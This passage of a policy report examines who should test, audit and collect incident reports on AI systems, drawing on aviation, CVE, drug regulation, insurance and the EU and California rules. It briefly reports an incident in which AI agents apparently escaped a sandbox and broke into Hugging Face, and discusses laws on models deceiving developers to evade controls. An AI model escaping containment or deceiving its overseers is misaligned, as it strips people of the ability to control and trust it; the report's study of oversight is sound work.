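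The nine cases show how governments divide the work, but not which divisions are best. Aviation is one of the main examples of heavy public involvement, yet manufacturers' employees had taken over most of the certification of the 737 MAX. A regulator's formal authority is therefore not enough to establish how much its staff still understand about the work they oversee.

Thurnherr and colleagues focus on who should develop a test. They set out eight criteria, although they promise nine in the abstract. Four concern the risk: the expertise needed to understand it, whether the work requires secret information, how urgent the test is, and how strongly the test's developer would want to prevent the harm. The other four concern the method: how much access to the model it needs, its cost, the technical skills it requires, and how easily others can verify that it works.

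Thurnherr and colleagues use the criteria to list everyone who could develop the test, then choose among them by speed and independence. If the best candidate has a conflict of interest, the government should ask whether it could detect a bad test and how long that would take. The government can write a test itself, hire experts to work with it, give grants to outside groups, or leave the work to AI companies.

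The memo adapts the earlier framework, and Merlin Stein contributed to both, so the agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. People from the UK institute, Apollo Research and SecureBio also co-wrote the memo, and all three organisations could gain work from its recommendations. Still, the criteria help explain why one division of labour would not suit every kind of test.

### Three tasks

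The two frameworks and the failures at Boeing and PIP suggest the following division for three common tasks.

| Task | Who designs the test? | Who collects the evidence? | Who judges it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons knowledge, using secret information | Government | Government | Government |
| Biological weapons knowledge, using public information | Several outside groups with public grants | Those groups | Government |
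| Bias in hiring software | Government sets the measure; auditors work out the details | Private auditors | Private auditors, with government rechecks |
| Safety procedures at a frontier developer | Government and auditors together | Private auditors | Government |

Whether governments should develop a test of biological weapons knowledge themselves depends on what the test requires. Thurnherr and colleagues propose that public institutes develop a test of whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced weapon, because it might require classified information and deep access to the model. Many useful tests require neither. To learn whether a model helps novices with publicly available biology, they propose that governments fund several outside groups to design experiments, and perhaps require AI companies to develop tests that others can verify. Several groups working separately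 are more likely to notice one another's mistakes.

In either case the government should judge the results, because a bad decision could harm people anywhere and some of the evidence about likely attackers is secret. If grant recipients do all the experiments, officials could become as dependent on them as the FAA was on Boeing. Government scientists should therefore repeat some of the work and design a few experiments of their own.

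A hiring-bias audit is much easier to delegate. Stein and colleagues leave audits of finished products out of their study, but their reasoning still applies. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs, and an employer's software selects 400 men and 280 women for interview. The women's selection rate is 28%, which is 70% of the men's rate of 40%. American guidelines from 1978 generally treat a ratio below 80% as a warning sign. An auditor can calculate this ratio without seeing inside the model, though finding out whether differences in qualifications explain the gap takes more work.

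Thousands of employers use such software, so no government could audit them all. But a lenient audit harms rejected applicants, who neither choose nor pay the auditor. The government should therefore set the measure, assign the auditors, and recheck a sample of their work using the original applications. It should also decide how large a gap is acceptable, because that is a political question about fairness as well as a statistical one.

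Checking a company's safety procedures looks like ordinary private auditing, and Stein and colleagues think private firms could do it efficiently. The PIP case shows what such a check has to include. Suppose a developer's policy says that two senior employees must approve every new internal use of an unreleased model. An auditor could read the policy, interview both employees and learn nothing about whether anyone follows it. A better auditor would pick 50 uses at random from the computer logs and look for the approvals. If 10% of all uses lacked approval, the chance of finding at least one would be

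1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 99.5%

The auditor would have to draw the sample directly from the logs, since a company could leave awkward cases off a list it prepared. The auditor would also need evidence that the logs were complete.

I would give the government a larger role in these checks than Stein and colleagues do. Their case for private auditors is strongest when there are many companies to audit, but only a few developers build the most advanced models. Private auditors could still collect most of the evidence, while public officials could judge whether the procedures are adequate and join some of the visits. Those officials would then have the experience to take over if an auditor failed.

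## Who should collect incident reports and data on AI in use

An auditor who samples a developer's logs learns only what happened before the visit. Other developers, officials and the public can learn from later problems only if somebody records and shares them. Aviation and software security have had shared reporting systems for decades. In aviation, much depends on who receives the reports. Software security shows what can happen when a single office funds the reporting.

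### What monitoring would record

Tests before release miss some rare faults and cannot cover later tools and updates, so monitoring has to continue after release. It also has to start before release, because a model can do harm while its developer is still testing it. One of the models behind the Hugging Face break-in was not yet on sale. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) doubt that this was an isolated case, since developers may run their unreleased models with fewer safeguards.

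A useful record would cover:

- **incidents**, meaning harm that happened, with the version of the model and the tools it was using;
- **near misses**, such as an agent that got out of its sandbox (an isolated test environment) but hurt nobody;
- **use**, including how many people rely on a system, in which sectors and for what;
- **changes**, such as new versions, new tools and loosened safeguards, with their dates;
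- **effects on people**, such as emotional dependence or wrongly refused benefits, which may become visible only across many cases.

Incident counts mean little without figures on use. Ten reports about a model that has handled 10 million conversations is a rate of one in a million. Twenty reports about a model that has handled a billion is a rate of one in 50 million, which is 50 times lower even though there are twice as many reports. A rise in reports is also much easier to explain if investigators can see that the developer changed the model the week before.

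### Why pooled reports are worth more

In autumn 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood an air traffic controller and narrowly missed a mountain. The pilots told United, but it had no way to warn other airlines. Six weeks later, the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board, according to NASA (2021).

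Pooling also helps people see patterns. Imagine that engineers begin to suspect a common fault only after seeing it three times in a year, and that each of six developers sees it 0.6 times a year on average. If the events are independent, the probability of seeing exactly k of them in a year is

P(k) = e^(−λ) λᵏ / k!

where λ is the average number per year. For one developer λ is 0.6, which gives about a 2% chance of seeing three or more. The chance that at least one of the six developers gets that far is about 13%. If all six pool their reports, λ becomes 3.6 and the chance rises to about 70%. Nobody has seen any extra events, but the same reports are now in one place.

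Pooling incident reports from different developers works only if they describe the same fault in similar terms, so somebody has to define common categories. Pooling also creates a free-rider problem. A developer can learn from its rivals' reports without filing any of its own, and its own reports may embarrass it.

### How American aviation divides the work

After the TWA crash, the FAA started a reporting programme in May 1975. But the FAA can fine pilots and suspend their licences, so pilots had reason not to report their mistakes. In April 1976 the space agency NASA began receiving the reports instead, through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA does aviation research but does not enforce the rules for pilots. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, describes NASA as a buffer between the people who report lapses and those who enforce the rules.

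The FAA still funds the system and offers reporters some protection. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the FAA will not fine or suspend a pilot who reports a violation within 10 days if it was inadvertent, involved no crime or accident, and did not reveal a lack of competence. The pilot must also have had no FAA violation in the previous five years. The FAA can still record that the violation took place.

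Two analysts, typically former pilots, controllers or mechanics, screen each report within five working days, and one of them may call the reporter for details. NASA then removes everything that could identify the reporter, returns the part of the form with the reporter's name as proof of filing, and destroys the original. Anyone can search the anonymous records online.

NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early years and 8,841 a month in 2023. By the end of that year, it had received almost 2.07 million reports and sent out 7,436 safety alerts, about one for every 280 reports. Many of the resulting fixes are small. Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that marked a closed area, and the FAA corrected two charts that showed different directions for aircraft to circle while waiting. It is hard to know how many accidents such fixes have prevented.

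NASA cannot order anyone to act on a report. In November 2018, after the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, a pilot used NASA's reporting system to complain that the flight manual was inadequate, and the second crash followed four months later. The reports also cannot show how common a problem is, because an increase in reports may mean only that more people chose to report it. Linda Connell, who ran the system until 2018, told InvestigateWest that its funding had been flat since 1997 and that her staff could fully process only 20% of reports.

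A third body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents. Congress made it fully independent of the transport department in 1975 because an investigator may have to conclude that the regulator contributed to a crash. The board can demand records, examine wreckage and question witnesses. It publishes its findings and recommends changes. Companies have somewhat less to fear from helping it because it cannot impose those changes or fine anyone, and because American law does not let people suing for damages use its reports as evidence.

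### The CVE catalogue and its single payer

Software security depends on a shared list of flaws called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Since 1999 the programme has given each publicly known flaw its own number, so that the company fixing it, the researcher who found it and the customers at risk all know they mean the same one. Several hundred organisations assign the numbers. The nonprofit MITRE manages the catalogue under a contract with CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, and anyone can use it for free.

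In April 2025 MITRE warned that its funding was about to run out. The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* reported that CISA extended the $57.8 million contract by 11 months just before it was due to expire. Hartman, a senior CISA official, said the problem was a "contract administration issue" and that the agency had never lacked the money. That is not very reassuring, because it means paperwork in one office could have interrupted a service that defenders worldwide rely on.

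Members of the CVE programme's board announced a new CVE Foundation to make the programme independent. They had long worried that a global resource with a single government sponsor might not stay neutral and secure, according to Krebs on Security's *Funding expires for key cyber vulnerability database* (2025).

A related database, NIST's National Vulnerability Database, had already fallen behind without losing its sponsor. A CVE entry may contain little more than notice that a flaw exists, so NIST adds how severe it is and which products it affects. In February 2024 NIST sharply cut back this work, and by September about 18,000 entries were waiting. The number of flaws was growing much faster than NIST's capacity to analyse them. SC Media's *CISA publishes framework for improving CVE program as vulnerability counts rise* (2026) reports that submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. In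 April 2026 NIST stopped trying to analyse every flaw and gave priority to the most serious ones, such as those that attackers were already using.

CVE's funding now looks more secure. CISA and MITRE renegotiated the contract in early 2026, and CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the programme appeared to have a protected line in CISA's budget. But ChannelNews' *Le financement du programme CVE finalement pérennisé par la Cisa* noted that even the programme's board could not see the new contract. In IT Brew's *The industry’s beloved CVE program is due for a change* (2026), board members from Intel and Microsoft still complained about funding and slow decisions. Congress has considered writing the programme into law, although officials warned in August against rules that would make it harder to adapt, according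 to DiMolfetta's *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026).

The programme's workload keeps growing, partly because AI finds flaws faster. It had published more than 67,000 entries by mid-September 2026, and one forecast is for 96,000 by the end of the year. CISA's new plan is meant to make the entries more reliable, but it sets no deadlines, according to IT Pro's *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (2026).

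CISA rejects privatisation and wants the data to stay free as a public good, according to CPO Magazine. Several governments and companies could still share the cost, so that no single budget decision could close the catalogue. Separate catalogues would also protect against closure, but they are riskier. The EU's cybersecurity agency opened its own database in 2025, and if such databases numbered the same flaws differently, users would lose the shared identifiers that made CVE valuable. An AI incident database could avoid both problems with one reporting format, several funders, and complete copies at other institutions that could take over if necessary.

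### Databases built from news stories

Two well-known public collections cover AI incidents. The nonprofit AI Incident Database opened in 2020. People submit links, mostly to news stories, and editors group the stories about each event. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor in 2023. Its software scans the world's news for AI systems that have caused harm or could have done so. In 2025 the OECD also proposed a common reporting form with 29 items, seven of them mandatory.

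Both collections are free, and no developer can veto an entry. But both depend on what journalists discover and find interesting. A fatal self-driving car crash will make the news, while a hundred people wrongly denied loans by software may never learn why. A rise in entries can also reflect more press attention. Neither collection has reliable figures for total use, so neither can be used to calculate how often a system fails.

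Much of what happens inside an AI developer never reaches the press. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, counts 80 known incidents at OpenAI but says the company did not give detailed information on dozens of them. A database built from news stories could contain very little about most of these incidents.

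### Reporting duties in California and the EU

Both California and the EU now require developers to report some incidents.

| | California's SB 53 | EU rules for the most capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | The EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | "Without undue delay"; the code of practice sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
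| Content | Date, a short description, why it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use | Under the code, also the chain of events and eventually the root cause |
| Public access | None to individual reports; anonymous yearly summary from January 2027 | Confidential |

In California, a report of an imminent danger goes to whichever authority can deal with it, such as the police. Members of the public can also report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services. Large developers must send the office summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. SB 53, whose text Counsel Stack reproduces, exempts all these reports and summaries from the state's public records law. The state may pass incident reports to legislators, the governor or the federal government after considering trade secrets and security.

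SB 53 took effect in January 2026, but it appears not to cover the best-known AI incident of that year, the Hugging Face break-in that summer. The law recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require actual harm, such as an injury or death, and the break-in injured nobody. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena think the break-in might meet the first two of these conditions, but that the third would be the hardest to satisfy.

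At a hearing in August, a state emergency official said the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. Similar break-ins by Anthropic's and Meta's models did not trigger the law's reporting requirement either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

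The gap was partly deliberate. Legislators responded to opposition by limiting some categories to incidents that cause harm, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). This excluded most near misses, the kind of event the United crew could have warned TWA about. Critics quoted by CalMatters (2025) add that the law does not cover discrimination, disinformation, or government systems that score people or accuse them of fraud.

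Even a report that qualified might not explain much. Arnold and Llerena would want to know how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions the agents had, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether earlier incidents had given it any warning. SB 53's "short and plain statement" need not include any of this. Arnold and Llerena propose requiring developers to report anything that is unexpected, reveals an advanced ability in a dangerous field, or shows that a safeguard failed. To keep the burden down, a company could send a brief notice first and a fuller account after dealing with the emergency.

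*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy. The law's first year looks disappointing by that standard, though the state may hold confidential reports. In August, OpenAI itself asked for an amendment requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. CalMatters reported that the governor's advisers have since recommended covering more incidents and cutting the reporting deadline to 48 hours.

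The EU's code of practice has a separate category for serious cybersecurity breaches, with a five-day reporting deadline. This category fits the Hugging Face break-in better than anything in SB 53, although it is less clear how the European rules apply to an unreleased model.

### What companies publish about use

AI companies have the best data on how people use their products, and some publish part of it. Anthropic began its Economic Index in February 2025. An Anthropic model summarises conversations and groups similar ones, and the software discards small groups so that researchers see totals instead of private chats. In the first edition, software and mathematical work made up 37% of the sampled conversations. A similar study that OpenAI published that September found that more than 70% of consumer messages to ChatGPT were unrelated to work.

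Data on AI in use can reveal effects that no one filing incident reports could count. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was about 1.2 million people a week. The estimate shows how many people a small change in ChatGPT's answers could affect, though it does not establish whether ChatGPT helped or harmed them.

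Each AI company decides what to measure, how to define it and when to publish. OpenAI's categories differ from Anthropic's, and their usage studies cover different products and periods, so nobody can combine their figures to find out how many hospitals or banks rely on AI. A national statistics office could ask every large developer for the same totals each quarter, such as active users by sector and hours of work by agents. These offices already collect sensitive business data under strict confidentiality laws.

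### Who should hold the data

| Holder | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Can demand reports and act on them | Companies and staff may admit as little as possible |
| Neutral agency | People can be frank with it | Cannot order a fix |
| Nonprofit | Can publish without permission from companies or officials | Sees little of what happens inside companies |
| Industry exchange | Can spread technical warnings quickly | The public and smaller developers may hear nothing |

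Supporters of a regulator can point out that voluntary reporting lets the worst companies stay silent. A regulator that learns of a dangerous fault can also order the developer to fix it, while NASA can only pass on a warning. But companies are less candid when they fear punishment. Bonta's lawsuit accuses OpenAI of ignoring signs that its agents were escaping and misleading the public about its controls. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

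If the accusations are true, the state has good reason to seek penalties. But OpenAI itself revealed its part in the break-in, and a rival's lawyers might now advise saying nothing. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* observed in July that other developers' silence did not mean they had had no such incidents.

Aviation avoids much of this conflict by using separate channels, and AI could do the same. Developers would have to report serious harm to a regulator, and reporting it would not give them immunity. Near misses would go to an agency without enforcement powers, and a company or employee that reported one promptly would not be penalized for an honest mistake. Employees who believed their company was breaking the law would need another channel, since NASA (2017) stresses that its aviation reporting system is not for whistleblowing or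 enforcement.

Anonymity would be harder to protect than in aviation. A report with the pilot's name removed could have come from any of hundreds of thousands of people, but only a few companies build frontier models, and a description of an unusual training method might identify one of them. The agency could publish the lesson without the date or technical details and give the full account only to people who needed it to fix the problem. Individual reporters would also need protection from their employers, because waiving government penalties, as the FAA can, would not stop a developer from firing an engineer.

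Trade secrets justify keeping some reports confidential, but not all of them. Arnold and Llerena argue that a report is of little use to a state agency that lacks the power or expertise to act on it. They want states to share more with the federal government, and the United States to share more with its allies. The EU's AI law already allows confidential exchanges with other countries that sign suitable agreements.

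Privacy is easier to protect in statistics than in incident reports. A company can search its own conversations using agreed definitions and send only the totals, while an outside auditor checks a sample of the searches. Investigators of a suicide or a fraud may need the conversation itself, but they can remove names before sharing what they learn.

In the United States, the government's AI centre could plausibly collect reports of near misses. Its lack of power over developers limits its ability to test their models, but would help here because companies would have less to fear from reporting to it. Its small budget and frequent changes of leadership are more serious problems, and the CVE scare shows the risk of making it the only funder. The AI Incident Database could continue alongside it, both to publish incidents that companies would rather not report and to show whether the confidential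 system was missing cases already in the news. The Frontier Model Forum could keep passing urgent technical warnings among its members, provided that the centre also received them and could alert everyone else at risk.

None of these bodies would be suited to investigating a major incident. METR and Redwood Research had to accept OpenAI's limits when they studied the Hugging Face break-in. According to Mission Local, the company confined them to an 18-day period even though it had detected irregular activity in May. An investigation board like those in aviation could have set its own scope, demanded the earlier records, and required OpenAI to let it examine the model mainly responsible.

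## Whether independent checking must be compulsory

Most AI developers in the United States can still choose whether to let outsiders check their systems before anything goes wrong. The White House accord relies on promises, and California has not yet enacted the testing regime its advisers recommended. Supporters of voluntary checking expect customers, insurers, investors and courts to create enough demand for it, while others think only a legal duty will do so.

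Companies and campaigners were already divided over compulsory checking when a US agency, the NTIA, asked for their views in 2023. The NTIA's *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024) reports that the trade union federation AFL-CIO wanted mandatory audits and Anthropic wanted mandatory adversarial testing, while OpenAI and the US Chamber of Commerce preferred voluntary commitments. The accounting firm PwC suggested a compromise in which companies would have to disclose any outside assurance or state that they had none. PwC sells assurance, but its proposal would help with the problem described earlier, that a developer with a bad result can stay silent and look the same as one that never ran the test.

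### Electrical goods and steam boilers

The best historical case for voluntary checking is Underwriters Laboratories (UL). Fire insurers had to pay when faulty wiring burned down buildings. William Merrill, who had inspected electrical installations at the 1893 world's fair in Chicago, persuaded insurers to fund a small testing laboratory. Manufacturers later covered its costs through fees, which they paid because insurers, builders and shops preferred goods with UL's mark. UL also sent inspectors to factories to check that later products matched the sample it had tested.

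Retailers can make such a mark matter quickly. When hoverboards began catching fire in late 2015, Amazon removed many of them and asked sellers for proof that their boards were safe. UL introduced a test for hoverboards' electrical systems early the next year. Within weeks, the US product safety regulator warned that it might seize or recall boards that did not meet UL's standard. This warning also pressured sellers who did not depend on Amazon.

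Governments had helped UL long before that. Many cities wrote the national electrical code into their building rules, and their inspectors looked for equipment that a trusted laboratory had approved. Federal rules now require such approval for much of the electrical equipment in American workplaces.

The German boiler associations also had help from the state. A brewery explosion that killed one person led to the first association, and Koivula and Tlaie note that a qualified technician could have spotted the fault. Owners joined voluntarily, but Prussia required boiler inspections whether or not they joined. In the 1870s it exempted members of recognised associations from inspection by state officials, so owners there had a choice of inspector but still had to have their boilers inspected.

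In the United States, the Hartford Steam Boiler company began selling insurance combined with inspections in 1866. It had a financial reason to inspect carefully, since it paid for the damage when a boiler it insured exploded. But boilers kept exploding, and after one killed 58 people at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, in 1905, the state wrote compulsory rules for boiler design and construction, and other states followed.

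Voluntary checking spread in these industries because the people who paid for it also bore many of the losses, and because fires and explosions were common enough for people to tell whether checking worked. The same conditions hold for everyday AI errors, but not for rare disasters that would mostly hurt people who had not paid for the checking.

### Drugs and aircraft

In 1937 the Tennessee company S. E. Massengill dissolved sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell but did not test whether it was toxic, and no law required it to. More than 100 people died, many of them children. Officials could seize the medicine only because Massengill had called it an "elixir", which wrongly implied that it contained alcohol. The American Medical Association had run a voluntary programme for reviewing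 drugs since 1905, but companies could ignore it.

Congress responded in 1938 with a law that made companies submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. The companies still ran and paid for the tests, but government scientists judged the results. If officials did not object within a set period, normally 60 days, the company could start selling the drug.

That deadline nearly let a second disastrous drug, the sedative thalidomide, onto the American market. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, held it up by repeatedly asking for more data. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval and also required proof that new drugs worked. Representative Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would bring back automatic approval, with a similar deadline, for AI models.

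Compulsory approval also has drawbacks. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 law had more than halved the number of new drugs reaching Americans each year. Other researchers dispute how much of the fall the law caused, but delaying a good drug can harm patients who need it. A slow review of AI models could likewise hold back useful ones.

American aviation companies asked to be regulated. In the early 1920s, Americans could build and fly an aircraft without a federal licence. Crashes, often by stunt pilots, frightened away passengers, investors and insurers, and careful companies had no convincing way to show that they were safer. Manufacturers and would-be airlines lobbied for federal rules, partly to avoid a different set in every state. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 made the Commerce Department responsible for licensing pilots and certifying aircraft.

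The aviation industry could not solve this lemons problem alone, because reckless pilots could have stayed out of any private scheme and kept crashing. Anthropic and OpenAI may have similar reasons for supporting compulsory assessment, though large companies can also benefit from rules that smaller rivals struggle to afford.

### Britain's assurance market

Britain has a market for AI assurance even though it has no general duty to buy it. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), published by the technology department, DSIT, estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance goods and services, employed 12,572 people and generated £1.01 billion of gross value added. Gross value added is lower than revenue because it subtracts what firms spend on the goods and services they use in production.

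These figures are a poor guide to independent checking, because only 84 of the firms specialised in assurance. Another 225 were AI developers, 182 were diversified businesses such as consultancies, and 33 were companies that had adopted AI and did the work in-house. The specialists were mostly small and contributed about £360 million. But their number had risen from 17 in a government study the year before, so the specialised market seems to be growing quickly.

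Customers mostly bought assurance to protect their reputations. In a DSIT survey of 1,347 business leaders, only 44% felt comfortable demonstrating that their AI systems complied with existing British regulations. Members of the public worried about a fairly narrow set of risks, so their purchases gave businesses little idea which other risks to address.

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), published that September, describes four barriers for outside assurance firms:

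- **Quality.** Customers cannot easily tell good services from bad ones, and technical standards are still developing.
- **Skills.** Firms struggle to find people who understand machine learning, law and governance, and no clear training route exists.
- **Information.** Companies are reluctant to share confidential data or do not know what an assessor needs.
- **Innovation.** Developers and assessors have few places to do research together, and investors have weak incentives to fund it.

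To improve quality, the government considered certifying people, methods or firms.

| Option | What it would certify | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Professional certification or registration | Individual assessors | It needs training and qualifications that are still missing |
| Process certification | A method, such as a bias audit | It is slow and expensive, and could suggest agreement on methods where none exists |
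| Accreditation | The assurance firm | Few suitable standards exist to judge firms against |

The government chose to start with people because it thought the market too immature for the other two. An assessor's general skills should also stay useful longer than a certificate for one method. In cybersecurity, for example, Common Criteria certification took six months to a year on average, and an AI developer might have replaced its model by then. The government did not want to create a regulated profession immediately, and suggested auditing as a first specialism.

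Progress has been slow. A consortium led by BCS, the professional body for computing, began work in June 2026 with an initial term of one year. Its members include Britain's national standards and accreditation bodies. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* lists its tasks as a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and a guide to the information assessors need. All three were still under way in September, according to *One year on* (2026) by the technology trade association techUK.

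The government also promised an £11 million fund for innovation in assurance. In January it announced a Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory. Find Tender's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026) values the contract at £10.5 million over four years. Under the roadmap, applications to the innovation fund were due to open in the spring, but in September techUK described the fund as just opening.

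Nearly all of this should improve the supply of assurance. A business that trusts assessors more may hire one more readily, but the roadmap doesn't require it to, so certified assessors may still lack clients.

### Why buyers ask for so little

Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* (March 2026) concludes that regulation, liability and market expectations drive demand for independent assurance, but that demand does not yet reflect its value. Wahl summarises the paper's reasons in *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market* (2026): many organisations do not know what could go wrong or that outside assessors exist, while others are waiting for the law to settle, fear exposing their secrets, or already have their own testers.

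Demand for independent checking seems weakest where earlier sections found the largest gaps in evidence. Pratt's *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?* reports that assessors at a workshop in Glasgow said monitoring after release was the service customers requested least. When asked which measures looked most promising, 46% of 76 people at the workshop chose legislation, and 41% chose transparency measures such as registers of AI uses and incident reporting. People who attend an assurance workshop may well profit from a law that requires assurance, so the vote is weak evidence that legislation would work. But they would have heard about strong voluntary demand if it existed.

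There are some signs of voluntary demand for independent checking. techUK says that investors now ask for assurance evidence before investing, and that procurement teams increasingly write AI governance into contracts. Lawsuits also give companies a reason to pay for accuracy tests. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is seeking more than $110 million from Google because an AI-generated search summary falsely said that the state's attorney general was suing the company.

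Buyers often don't know what to ask for. According to WiredGov's account of a workshop on AI procurement, they rarely request model cards, which describe a model's abilities and limits, because few procurement staff can interpret them. Governments could help without regulating anyone. Partnership on AI recommends that they favor AI suppliers that have independent assurance, and eventually make it a condition of bidding. Less expert buyers could then rely on an expert public buyer for some of the scrutiny, but only for products that governments want to buy.

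### Insurers in 2026

Fire insurers helped to create UL, but many insurers today are trying to limit their exposure to AI. Verisk, whose standard policy wording most American commercial insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes three forms. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and advertising claims arising from generative AI, and the others remove part of that cover. AIG, WR Berkley and Great American have also asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusion immediately.

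The insurance industry is divided over covering AI. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told insurers that AI exclusions would be a "backward step" and that it will advise clients to look elsewhere. Leading cyber insurers have started to cover AI explicitly. But Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) warns that a $5 million policy might pay only $500,000 for an AI claim. It might pay nothing if a company's own AI agent deleted its data using a valid password, because there was no intruder.

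More than 90% of the AI risk that insurers cover is "silent", meaning the policy neither includes nor excludes it, according to figures from the broker Aon in Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. An insurer that has not priced a risk is unlikely to offer a discount for an audit of it.

Frontier developers cannot buy nearly as much insurance as they want. The reinsurer Munich Re insures errors by AI models for up to $50 million, while the largest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it. One reason is that a fault in a popular model could hurt thousands of businesses at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of a $100,000 claim in a given year. If the claims are independent, about 100 businesses will claim each year, for a total of about $10 million, and the total will rarely exceed $13 million. If all the businesses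 use the same model and one fault would hit them all, the average yearly cost is still $10 million, but the insurer will owe $1 billion in about one year out of a hundred. Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of linked claims.

Insurance creates some demand for testing. Specialist insurers often run simulations to estimate a system's error rate before they agree to cover it. David Sacks, a member of the White House's AI task force, has suggested that insurers could strengthen the White House accord by refusing to cover executives who had received an internal report of a safety problem. That might make executives act on reports, but it might also make them discourage staff from writing any.

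Partnership on AI expects insurance to increase demand for assurance eventually, but does not consider it a ready-made solution. Insurers need reliable tests and loss data to set prices, and the assurance ecosystem currently lacks both. Even a market led by insurers would therefore probably need some public help to start, such as government funding for the tests or a requirement to provide the data.

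### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and test them adversarially, but it does not require an outsider to do this. Signatories to the code of practice that accompanies the act agree to bring in qualified, independent external evaluators, with two exceptions. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the process. It can also proceed without outside evaluators if it searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

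The second exception is understandable while there are only a few hundred specialists in the world, because a strict rule could delay a model's release when every evaluator was busy. But it also rewards developers who don't search hard for an evaluator, especially since the European Commission had not yet decided in June who counts as qualified. A public list of approved evaluators and the dates they were available would make it much easier to check a developer's claim that it couldn't find one.

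Signing the code is voluntary. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, that Elon Musk's company accepted only the safety and security chapter, and that Meta refused. Meta must still comply with the act, but it can try to show compliance by other means, which need not include the code's outside evaluations.

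The act also covers "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring. Companies will have to assess these systems before selling them, but for most of the listed uses they can do this themselves. The EU has postponed these rules until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Even after the rules take effect, they may not create a large market for independent assessors.

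The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, the month its powers took effect. It asked developers of the most advanced models about safety, monitoring after release and independent external evaluations, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

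These requests are a preliminary step, although a company can be fined for misleading answers. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. The Commission also has to consider how the US government might react. President Trump threatened retaliation in July after the EU announced a fine for Google under a different law.

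### Box-ticking and New York's hiring law

Compulsory audits might satisfy the law without discovering anything. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations assessed only because the law requires it tend to do the minimum. Assessors then find it harder to get the cooperation they need to change how a company works. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator, worries more about companies that test voluntarily just to reassure the public, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this.

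Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The auditor compares selection rates or scores across sexes and ethnic groups. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

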